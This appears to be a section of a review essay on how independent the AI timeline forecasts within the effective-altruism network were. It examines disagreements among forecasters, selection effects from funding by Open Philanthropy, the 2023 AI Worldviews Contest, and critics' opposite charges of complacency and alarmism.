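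Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) argued in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They also argued that the community's recruitment and research reinforced each other. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

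They illustrated this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. The student chooses a career because of those debates, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. The student's books, colleagues and career advice all come from one community, so two such students could easily start from the same assumptions about AI, even though nobody in the story copies a forecast.

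On the podcast, Ahmed said that many recruits had read the same few books and came from a handful of mainly technical disciplines. Researchers posted work on forums without peer review, and others built on it very quickly because they considered the problem urgent. That speed can help people find mistakes, but it also leaves less time to catch them before others rely on the work.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the Princeton study as evidence of a risk of "monoculture" in a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It recommends requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check them. But checking takes time, and many people deferred to Cotra even though she had already shared her model publicly.

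The Princeton study gives a plausible explanation of how forecasters could come to share assumptions, but it does not measure how often they copied dates or how closely their errors correlate. Starting with one funder's grants also makes researchers more likely to find people who know each other. Ahmed is also a critic of the field, and said on the podcast that established institutions had fallen for its "hype".

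Interviews have revealed more disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 loosely structured interviews with AI safety experts. Many expected the first human-level AI to resemble a larger language model with some added abilities, but others thought it would take major breakthroughs. However, all of them at least partly accepted that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so the interviews are of little use for explaining how people came to share that belief.

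## How much did forecasters inside the network disagree?

Members of the network have often disagreed by decades about when TAI will arrive, and defenders cite this as evidence that members were not just repeating one another. The disagreements are well documented, but how strongly they show independence depends on what people disagreed about.

### Different models and different weights

Open Philanthropy's bio anchors report gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while its semi-informative priors report gave 11%. Davidson later built a third model there, which estimated how much AI would speed up its own development. A researcher who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled that this model gave significantly earlier dates than bio anchors.

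Cotra and Davidson disagreed less than the gap between 47% and 11% suggests. Davidson's priors leave out nearly everything known about AI, so someone could accept his estimate as a starting point and still move to Cotra's after looking at trends in computing. Davidson's third model also extended hers.

The eight staff members at Epoch AI disagreed more directly, because they all judged the same five models. Epoch AI anonymously published the weights each person gave the models. The last column below applies those weights to the models' chances of TAI by 2050.

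| Staff member | Bio anchors | Semi-informative priors | Other three models | Chance of TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 38% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 16% |

Forecasters inside the network gave bio anchors weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83, so they disagreed about the best-known model despite being colleagues with a common office culture and main funder. Their averages would have ranged from 16% to 41%.

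All eight forecasters gave between 57% and 92% of their weight to Open Philanthropy's two models. They disagreed mainly about which of the two to trust. No choice of weights could have produced a chance above 47%, because none of the five models gave a higher one.

### The 2017 exercise at Oxford

In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute to draw a curve showing the probability of AGI by each year. Eight people, including Ord, drew curves without seeing anyone else's. The curves passed 50% in 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median is 2034, and leaving out any one person's curve would not change it.

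Ord didn't publish the medians until December 2025, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He read them from his records ("Looking at them now"), so they don't depend on his memory. He was responding to Yudkowsky's charge that Oxford's effective altruists had expected AI too late, and he thought the dates had held up well.

This is some of the best evidence of disagreement within the network. The extremes are 55 years apart. People drew their curves separately, so nobody could adjust a date to match a colleague's during the exercise, but they could have influenced each other beforehand. Will MacAskill recalled in the same discussion that 2017 was the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when a couple of leading safety researchers had begun arguing that AGI might be five years away and the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero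 had frightened people. Five of Ord's eight dates fall between 2032 and 2035. Those five people may have reasoned separately to similar dates or absorbed them from the same conversations.

Caution is also warranted because Ord did not say how the group defined AGI, and he released the figures eight years later, when they supported his side of an argument. They do show that, three years before bio anchors appeared, most of this group expected AGI earlier than its median of 2052.

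### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

The fullest record of an argument between members of the network is *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue from November 2023 (Karnofsky's 2021 essay has the same title). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, moderated. The participants were Cotra, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, and each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. All three forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023, so different definitions cannot explain the gaps between their answers. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

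Cotra and Kokotajlo both used Cotra's model or Davidson's extension of it, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation needed for TAI was a few orders of magnitude lower. He had come to trust the comparison with the human brain less, and he thought a model could learn mostly from very short tasks, with only a little training on long ones. For example, he suggested 100 trillion predictions of the next moment and 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each.

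By 2023, Cotra had come to agree with much of this. She still expected that more work would be needed, because language models were poor at learning unfamiliar skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange inputs. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had expected.

The forecasters also disagreed about delays. Kokotajlo would add about three years to allow for things going wrong, and thought the others were stretching the whole forecast in proportion. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody extending the trend from decades of steady improvement in computer chips halves the slope to allow for delays.

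Their nine-year gap came partly from how the model works, because a modest disagreement about computation can produce a large one about years. In 2023, AI companies could still increase training computation quickly just by spending more. Cotra expected this to become much harder within three or four years, once a training run cost tens of billions of dollars and further growth required new chip factories. She gave AI a 25% chance of reaching the milestone before then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. A forecaster who thinks AI will narrowly miss that period of easy growth gets a much later median date. Cotra's 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would have raised it to 50%.

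Erdil doubted Davidson's model itself. He gave a 50% chance that, 30 years later, he would think it had captured most of what mattered. He said that if he had been sure of this, his date would have been close to Cotra's. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it to take much longer. For example, if he gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving within 40 years assuming the model was right, and a 15% chance assuming it was wrong, his overall chance would be 50%. His doubt about the model could therefore explain the whole 27-year gap between his date and Cotra's, even if he accepted all her inputs.

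His doubt was partly about his own reasoning. He had once thought the computation performed by evolution was a solid upper limit on what AGI could need. He later noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to make the estimate. The correction turned out not to matter, but he had missed it at first, and he expected that he was missing other things.

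Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which AI became superintelligent in late 2026. Each of them gave a probability of AGI by 2027 before the scenario began and after each of its stages.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a larger model can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: it becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
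| Early 2025: a better model can play some games at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: AI roughly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does almost all AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil started far apart but interpreted the evidence similarly. Between the start and late 2025, Kokotajlo's odds rose by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. If this kind of progress was less significant than they thought, all three would have made a similar mistake. Erdil later went to 95% because he read the early 2026 stage as AI running an entire laboratory, and he said he would go much lower if it only did the research. These were quick estimates, and Cotra and Erdil both found the stages too vague to judge precisely.

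### Dates given in 2025 and 2026

All three returned to the dialogue in early 2025. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. Cotra's had become substantially earlier, mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. Erdil's estimate had fallen from 40 years to 30.

A few months later, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance that it would take 10 years or less. Erdil noted that many others at Epoch expected it much sooner. Epoch had just released a podcast episode with Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025). *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* (2025) gives Erdil's median for US economic growth above 5% a year as between 2055 and 2060. That is 10 to 15 years after his median date for remote work,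 though he may also have changed his mind between the two statements.

In 2021, Karnofsky gave "at least 10%" as the chance of TAI by 2036. He wrote that he could sympathise with an estimate of 40% or 50%, but would struggle to see where someone was coming from if they went higher. In December 2025, he wrote that he now put the chance above 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031.

Matthew Barnett, replying in the same debate, gave a median of about 2045 for TAI. He used Cotra's strict definition, software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or by 20% to 30% a year. AI could take over most remote work well before it sped up growth that much, so he and Karnofsky may disagree by less than 14 years.

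The AI Futures Project revises its dates more often than anyone else in the network. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August, the three forecasters' medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030. Their uncertainty differed even more, with 80% ranges ending in April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

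In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had converged, and that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

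| Forecaster | Stated | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045 |
| Karnofsky | December 2025 | TAI | Over 50% by about 2031 |
| Matthew Barnett | December 2025 | AI that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast | Median about 2045 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
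| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

These statements are up to 19 months apart, and Erdil and Matthew Barnett may have changed their views since. Epoch has also tested AI on tasks that its staff regularly do, and the best models earned 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). AI had failed every task in an earlier trial by their colleague Anson Ho, who forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

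### Disagreement over the frame

Although these forecasters gave different dates, most accepted the bio anchors framework, in which the timing of TAI depends mainly on when someone can afford enough computation.

Kokotajlo at least considered alternatives before choosing Cotra's method. In 2020 he looked at about half a dozen, including surveys of scientists, trends in economic growth, financial markets and Davidson's priors, and they seemed worse the more he thought about them. By Lackey's standard, his agreement with Cotra carries some weight as evidence, because he assessed her method before adopting it.

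Others used the frame with less confidence. The researcher who recalled Open Philanthropy's three models considered computation-based forecasts a poor method, but better than the alternatives. Bio anchors assumes that the computation in a brain is a guide to how much a machine needs. One argument for this is that human designs tend to trail nature's by a similar margin in different fields. The researcher found that claim hard to reconcile with how differently evolution and engineers work, and knew of only an eight-page document supporting it.

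Another participant replied that the best available model may still be unlikely to be right, and that adding one unlikely hypothesis should barely change a forecast. The researcher answered that, even if many details were wrong, the general framework had a "medium" chance of being a good one, which is not far from Erdil's 50%.

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's approach altogether. His institute, MIRI, had received a grant from Open Philanthropy, so he counts as part of the network here. He summarised his reply to her as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". If pressed, he would say that her dates were too late, but he did not think anyone could build a sound forecast on her premises, even one that gave the early dates he found more plausible. Internal dissent did not impress him either, unless it had affected where the money went.

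Yudkowsky's dissent was the most thorough and the hardest to include in a review, because he gave no date. Another participant inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from his half-serious bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and his joke that a child conceived in late 2022 had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. Yudkowsky maintained that saying "I don't know" was better than giving wrong numbers.

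By 2025 Erdil had moved further from the framework. He estimated that AI able to do all remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year, then asked when the industry's revenue would reach that level. He got seven or eight years by extrapolating the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue growth, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he settled on about 20 years. He also doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone, because researchers need computing power and real-world data to test their ideas. He gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade without much more hardware.

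Even so, Erdil supported his date with a comparison to the brain. He calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations per second. He estimated that a human brain performs 10^15, or about 10^25 for eight billion people, so AI would have roughly ten times humanity's computing power. Cotra had used brains to estimate the computation needed to train one model, whereas Erdil used them to estimate the computation needed to run enough AI to do the world's work. If brains are a poor guide to what machines need, both estimates are less reliable. The AI Futures Project now also uses Erdil's other input, revenue, as one of its methods.

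Within the network, Yudkowsky, Erdil and the Epoch staff member who gave bio anchors a weight of only 0.14 disagreed with the frame. Such disagreement was rarer than disagreement about inputs. Some of them expected AI earlier than Cotra did and some later.

### Why the spread of dates is weak evidence

Subtracting one date from another cancels any error they share. With v and r again standing for the variance and correlation of the errors, the average squared gap between two forecasts is

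2v(1 − r).

Suppose that two forecasters typically differ by about 14 years, a squared gap of 200. That gap could arise if each were typically wrong by about 10 years with unrelated errors (v = 100, r = 0), or by about 32 years with closely related errors (v = 1,000, r = 0.9). The average of ten forecasts would typically be off by about 3 years in the first case and about 30 years in the second.

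Close agreement is just as ambiguous. The AI Futures Project's forecasters converged in November 2026 mainly because of one report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a result with a probability of less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's August model. The forecasters therefore had good reason to change their minds without copying one another. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall speedup were as low as 1.3 times, in which case they would probably all have moved too far in the same direction.

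Forecasters can also settle some of their differences before they publish. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo recalled that he and Cotra had disagreed about how much early AI would speed up research, until both adopted Davidson's model of it. Cotra described her date as a little later than Carl Shulman's, which was later than Kokotajlo's. She gave Shulman's views more weight than anyone else's.

According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo similarly deferred in part to Lifland and Greenblatt in August 2026, when he chose a doubling time for uplift of five months rather than the three and a half that Anthropic's surveys suggested. The longer doubling time delays the Automated Coder by about six months in his simple model. The published gap between him and Lifland was therefore smaller than it would have been if Kokotajlo had relied on the surveys alone.

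How forecasters revised their estimates is a better test of their independence than how much those estimates differed. If their errors were unrelated, new evidence should lead some to move their forecasts later and others to move them earlier. But Cotra, Karnofsky and Erdil all moved theirs earlier, although their original forecasts were decades apart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that forecasts she had made in January already looked much too cautious in March. She had expected the best AI at the end of the year to manage software tasks that take a person about 24 hours, and one released in February was already managing tasks of about 12 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that people well outside the network had also underestimated AI progress.

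Kokotajlo is the main exception. His median for remote jobs was still 2027 in early 2025, but by the end of that year he did not expect even the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, until late 2029. He returned to a 2027 forecast during 2026.

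## Did the main funder's views shape which dates were believed and paid for?

Cotra, Karnofsky and Erdil may all have dated TAI too late because they read the same evidence in the same way. A funder can also spread an error by supporting the people who make it. Critics have accused Open Philanthropy of doing this in opposite directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks its money favoured people who expected AI late and thought it fairly safe. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, thinks the same money funded alarm about AI.

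### How a grant can affect a forecast

A funder can ask for a particular conclusion or make a grant depend on it, but none of the critics discussed below says that Open Philanthropy told a forecaster which date to publish.

Researchers can also guess what a funder wants to hear and favour it without anyone asking. When choosing between two defensible inputs, they might pick the one that gives a more respectable date, perhaps without noticing why.

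If a funder supports people whose reasoning it already finds convincing, they will publish more and train more newcomers, and their view will become more common even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers' past forecasts could help to distinguish this kind of selection from pressure. Pressure would move a researcher's date after they began seeking grants, whereas selection would change the mix of people in the field while each person's date stayed the same.

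*Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, by the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017), illustrates this with a medical disaster. Around 1980, many cardiologists thought that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, was cautious, and his colleagues tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look better.

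Drug companies funded the researchers Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept the views he had always held, published a great deal and became influential. In this way the companies biased the field without corrupting any researcher. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

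Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 researchers comparing a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each researcher tries whichever option seems better and learns from everyone's results. Their methods differ, so some honest researchers measure the drug's success rate as higher than 45%. A company funds anyone whose method puts it above 48%, which lets them run more trials. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of researcher k with probability

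E_k / (sum of E over all the researchers),

where E is the number of trials each researcher runs per round. A funded researcher therefore produces more of the evidence and also trains more of the next generation.

For example, suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials, and 4 of them use a method the company likes. Those 4 run 20% of the trials. If the company pays each of them to run another 100, they run 700 of the 1,900 trials, or 37%, and train 37% of newcomers. Once 7 researchers use the method and all 7 have this funding, they run 56% of the trials.

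In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, although grants never directly changed anyone's beliefs. Selection only worked if researchers used different methods, because otherwise the company had no basis for choosing between them.

A second funder with no stake in the result can make matters worse. Suppose it supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials. A researcher who can run 60 qualifies if the company pays for 20 more, while an unfunded colleague who runs 70 does not. The second funder did much better when it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

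Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that a real company would not know each researcher's success rate in advance. They built a version of the model in which the company had to learn these rates, and its choice of whom to fund still biased the field. Awarding some grants at random seemed to counteract the bias.

A funder's preferences can affect which work gets selected even if the funder has no product to sell. Open Philanthropy had none, although its main donor did own shares in an AI company. A funder that likes long quantitative reports will get more of them, and newcomers will learn to forecast by reading them. If another donor then rewards whoever has published the most, its money will support the same point of view. The simulation cannot show how much of this happened in AI forecasting, because nobody has measured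 how much grants increased each forecaster's influence.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists at Oxford had put AI's arrival too late and underestimated its danger, and that these beliefs had controlled funding. His main examples were Cotra's median timeline of about 30 years and Carlsmith's report, which put the risk of catastrophe at around 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that views like these would decide MIRI's chances of a grant, so MIRI should address them if it wanted money.

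He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT was released, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count dissent among its staff as evidence. He called himself an "organizational-psychology cynic" and expected institutions to invite dissenters to talks and parties without giving them any power.

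The heart-drug case supports him on this point. Researchers who doubted the drug companies' preferred measure attended a conference on how regulators should test the drugs, but none of them got to present.

Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy had chosen and rewarded people for having certain opinions, and that researchers knew "where their bread is buttered". He therefore blamed Open Philanthropy more than Cotra, though he had no estimate of how much selection and incentives each contributed.

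Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy, partly agreed. If he had to ascribe beliefs to the whole organisation around 2020, he would choose a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. The main disagreement was therefore over how those beliefs had affected its spending.

### The replies

Karnofsky oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He recalled spending significant time then considering what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was ample reason to act urgently. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk, but not the exact probability of every future price.

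He also thought that doing what people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have been worse. He recalled that many of them had favoured funding more alignment research and less policy work. He gave no documents from those years showing how the planning had affected particular grants.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research found some written evidence in Karnofsky's 2016 post. Karnofsky said there that AI would probably have been a focus even if he had put the chance of TAI within 20 years below 10%, but that his higher estimate was important for giving it such high priority. The possibility of early TAI was therefore already affecting Open Philanthropy's spending plans six years before ChatGPT.

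Shlegeris also believed that most of the main funder's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. This was his impression rather than a count of grants. He attributed it to many staff thinking they could do more good in those scenarios. A funder could reasonably spend most of its money on a scenario it considered unlikely. For example, if there is a 10% chance that TAI arrives early, and a grant would do ten times as much good in that case as if TAI arrived late, the grant's expected value is 0.1 × 10 = 1 from the early case and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the late one.

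This is a good answer to the charge about grants, but it doesn't settle whether the funder's views affected what people believed. Open Philanthropy could have funded research that would be useful if TAI came early, while the best-known report by its staff led readers to expect TAI around 2050.

Yudkowsky's complaint was partly about that effect. He imagined someone urging passengers into the lifeboats of a sinking ship while an expert in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week. Shlegeris replied that the expert in this story was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink. Yudkowsky also thought that papers funded "just in case" tended to do more harm than good.

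Shah once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their opinion, but they refused to give it because they did not want grantees adapting to the funder's beliefs. This frustrated Shah, who argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to do that, though he acknowledged that researchers might have conformed anyway.

He is recalling a single conversation, but his story is evidence that at least one person at Open Philanthropy took the problem seriously. It isn't evidence about how applicants were selected, because someone who keeps an opinion from applicants can still use it to choose between them.

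Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, public forecasts from around that time left out some of the earliest dates. A reader suggested that people in this position publish a hash, a digital fingerprint that could later prove what they had written.

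The best reply about forecasting concerned Davidson's third model, which gave earlier dates than bio anchors but came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who had worked on the project said that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features and responding to feedback, and that an almost final report was ready well before ChatGPT. Shah also doubted that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until short timelines became respectable, reasoning that a dysfunctional organisation could not have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy, found the report and polished it so quickly.

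This is a first-hand recollection, and the spreadsheet could confirm it. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to pay for work that pointed to earlier dates. That only partly meets Yudkowsky's test, because Davidson was writing reports, not deciding who got grants.

Other evidence is closer to Yudkowsky's account. According to one participant, Open Philanthropy wrote in its report on a grant to MIRI that it had considered amounts from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lowest because of the signal the grant would send. The participant had also heard that academics dismissed MIRI's staff as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. This rumour is weak evidence, but anyone can check the grant report. If the participant described it correctly, concern about how a grant would look reduced the budget of a group with unusually strong fears about AI, but this doesn't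 show that MIRI's timelines were the reason.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy also paid people to challenge its views. Schukraft (2022) announced plans for a contest in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, nine days before ChatGPT appeared. It replaced a contest that the FTX Future Fund had started before the fund collapsed. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by January 2043 or, if AGI arrived by 2070, the chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe.

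Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* assigned the judging to the funder's own employees and contractors. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the underlying ideas. An essay that convinced the judges that AGI was closer than they thought could therefore have scored as well as one that made them less worried.

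The rules also excluded any entry that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill of Sponsor". The clause was listed alongside obscenity and defamation, so it was probably standard legal wording. But Open Philanthropy alone decided what broke the rule, which might have discouraged entrants from arguing that its timelines had led it to waste money. Nobody in the 2025 dispute mentioned an essay losing for this reason.

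*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) does not name the judges, so that entrants could not write for one person's beliefs. The judges' estimates ranged from 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from 5% to 50% for catastrophe. Three months after ChatGPT's release, no judge thought AGI more likely than not within 20 years, although Cotra had already moved her median for TAI to 2040. These estimates are some of the best documentary support for Yudkowsky's description of what Open Philanthropy believed.

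The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader judging panel because he considered effective altruists' views on AI strong and unusual. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put only one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with outside experts. He expected this contest to reinforce effective altruists' opinions.

Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink and expected most entries to come from people with the same basic outlook as Open Philanthropy. He had considered outside judges, but the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which outsiders could not easily represent. Other commenters agreed. Thorstad replied that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds convincing may differ from good arguments.

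The contest attracted 135 submissions. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, by Schukraft, lists six winners, who shared $225,000. Only one winning essay was about timelines. In it, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they expected it to go well or badly. Because rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

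The other five concerned risk. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* put the chance of catastrophe at about 1.6%, below the panel's lowest estimate. David Wheaton argued that AI was less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. Quintin Pope rejected human evolution as evidence that AI might suddenly outgrow attempts to make it safe. Michael Cohen defended AI that learns by imitating people. The later version, Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, left open whether other types of AI might cause extinction.

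Freitas-Groff (2023) reached the most mixed conclusion, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He compared AGI with earlier events, such as the arrival of humans among other species and the invention of other dangerous technologies. Depending on how he combined these comparisons, his average estimates were 0.03% to 4% for the chance of human extinction by 2070, but 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control. He called this a "non-speculative case for concern".

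| Winner | Prize | Direction of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chow, Halperin and Mazlish | $50,000 | Later TAI, unless markets are wrong |
| Pope | $50,000 | Lower risk |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | Lower risk |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Low risk of extinction, higher chance of AI control |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Lower risk from one type of AI |
| Bates | $25,000 | Lower risk |

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters expected slower AI progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI.

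Yudkowsky wrote in 2025 that all the prize money had gone to critiques arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. He compared this to tolerating only critics of Stalin who say the country needs two Stalins. He was mostly right about the winners, since none argued mainly for earlier AGI or greater danger. But only half the prize money went to essays that simply argued for lower risk, by Pope, Wheaton and Bates, and the rest went to essays with more qualified conclusions.

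How strongly the winners' views suggest that the judges were biased depends partly on the mix of entries, and Schukraft does not say in the announcement how many entries were on each side. Suppose the judges had no preference and half of the strong entries were more sceptical of AI than the panel. The chance that all six winners would be sceptical is then 1 in 64, or about 2%. It would be 26% if 80% of the strong entries were sceptical, and 53% if 90% were.

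Some imbalance is therefore unsurprising, particularly on risk, where most people outside the field were probably less worried than the judges. The same reasoning does less to explain why no winning essay argued for earlier AGI, because estimates of 10% to 45% left plenty of room to argue that the panel expected it too late.

A prize also did not mean that the judges agreed with the essay. Schukraft said they had sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. One participant in the 2025 dispute had the impression that Open Philanthropy was not excited by the entries and would never have held the contest if FTX had not started one and then collapsed. The judges chose the winners in 2023, so the contest is only indirect evidence about the years before ChatGPT, the period Yudkowsky asked about.

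### The charge that the money promotes alarm

In November 2025, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich effective altruists. Fortune reported that he relied on Weiss-Blatt's research into the field's funding. He later warned that pessimism could cause America to lose its lead in AI (Fortune, 2026).

The Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* had made a narrower version of the charge. It reported that a group funded by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It also raised the concern that fears of an AI apocalypse could draw attention away from other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

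These investigations are good evidence of who paid for what, but they do not prove that the grants caused the public's distrust, which could also come from worries about jobs, privacy or the economy. Sacks's claim would be stronger if he could show that people who had heard little from these groups trusted AI more.

The charge doesn't fit Open Philanthropy's timeline reports well. Two reports that put TAI decades away would be an odd choice for a funder that wanted to spread alarm about the speed of AI. The contest doesn't fit well either, because it rewarded people who thought the risk was lower than the judges did. *AI 2027* would be a better example for Sacks, but the AI Futures Project's grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund all came from Tallinn.

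Donors' choices about whom to fund could still have encouraged alarm in the wider field. A donor who believes AI is dangerous will fund people to study the danger, and those people will tend to take it seriously already. This could produce a large literature on how AI might go wrong and very little by people who think the subject is not worth studying. That imbalance would affect estimates of risk more than estimates of dates.

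Open Philanthropy rejected the apocalyptic label and emphasised AI's potential, according to the news aggregator Briefly. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed to a critic's own interests, noting that Sacks had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. At the time, he was accusing Anthropic of supporting regulation to hold back smaller rivals.

The AI industry was also spending heavily to promote its own view. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, described a political fund that supports AI-friendly candidates and opposes strict regulation, as Sacks does. Its backers included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. The fund's $100 million is not directly comparable with Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure,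 which included research grants over many years.

Sacks's investments do not make his claim false, just as a grant does not make a forecast wrong. But a company, like a grantmaker, could bias the debate without asking anyone to lie, by promoting researchers who already think AI is safe.

### What opposite accusations can show

Anyone whose date for AI falls between two extremes will seem complacent to people who expect it sooner and alarmist to people who expect it much later, whether the date is right or wrong. Accusations of both complacency and alarm therefore don't show that the funder got the balance about right.

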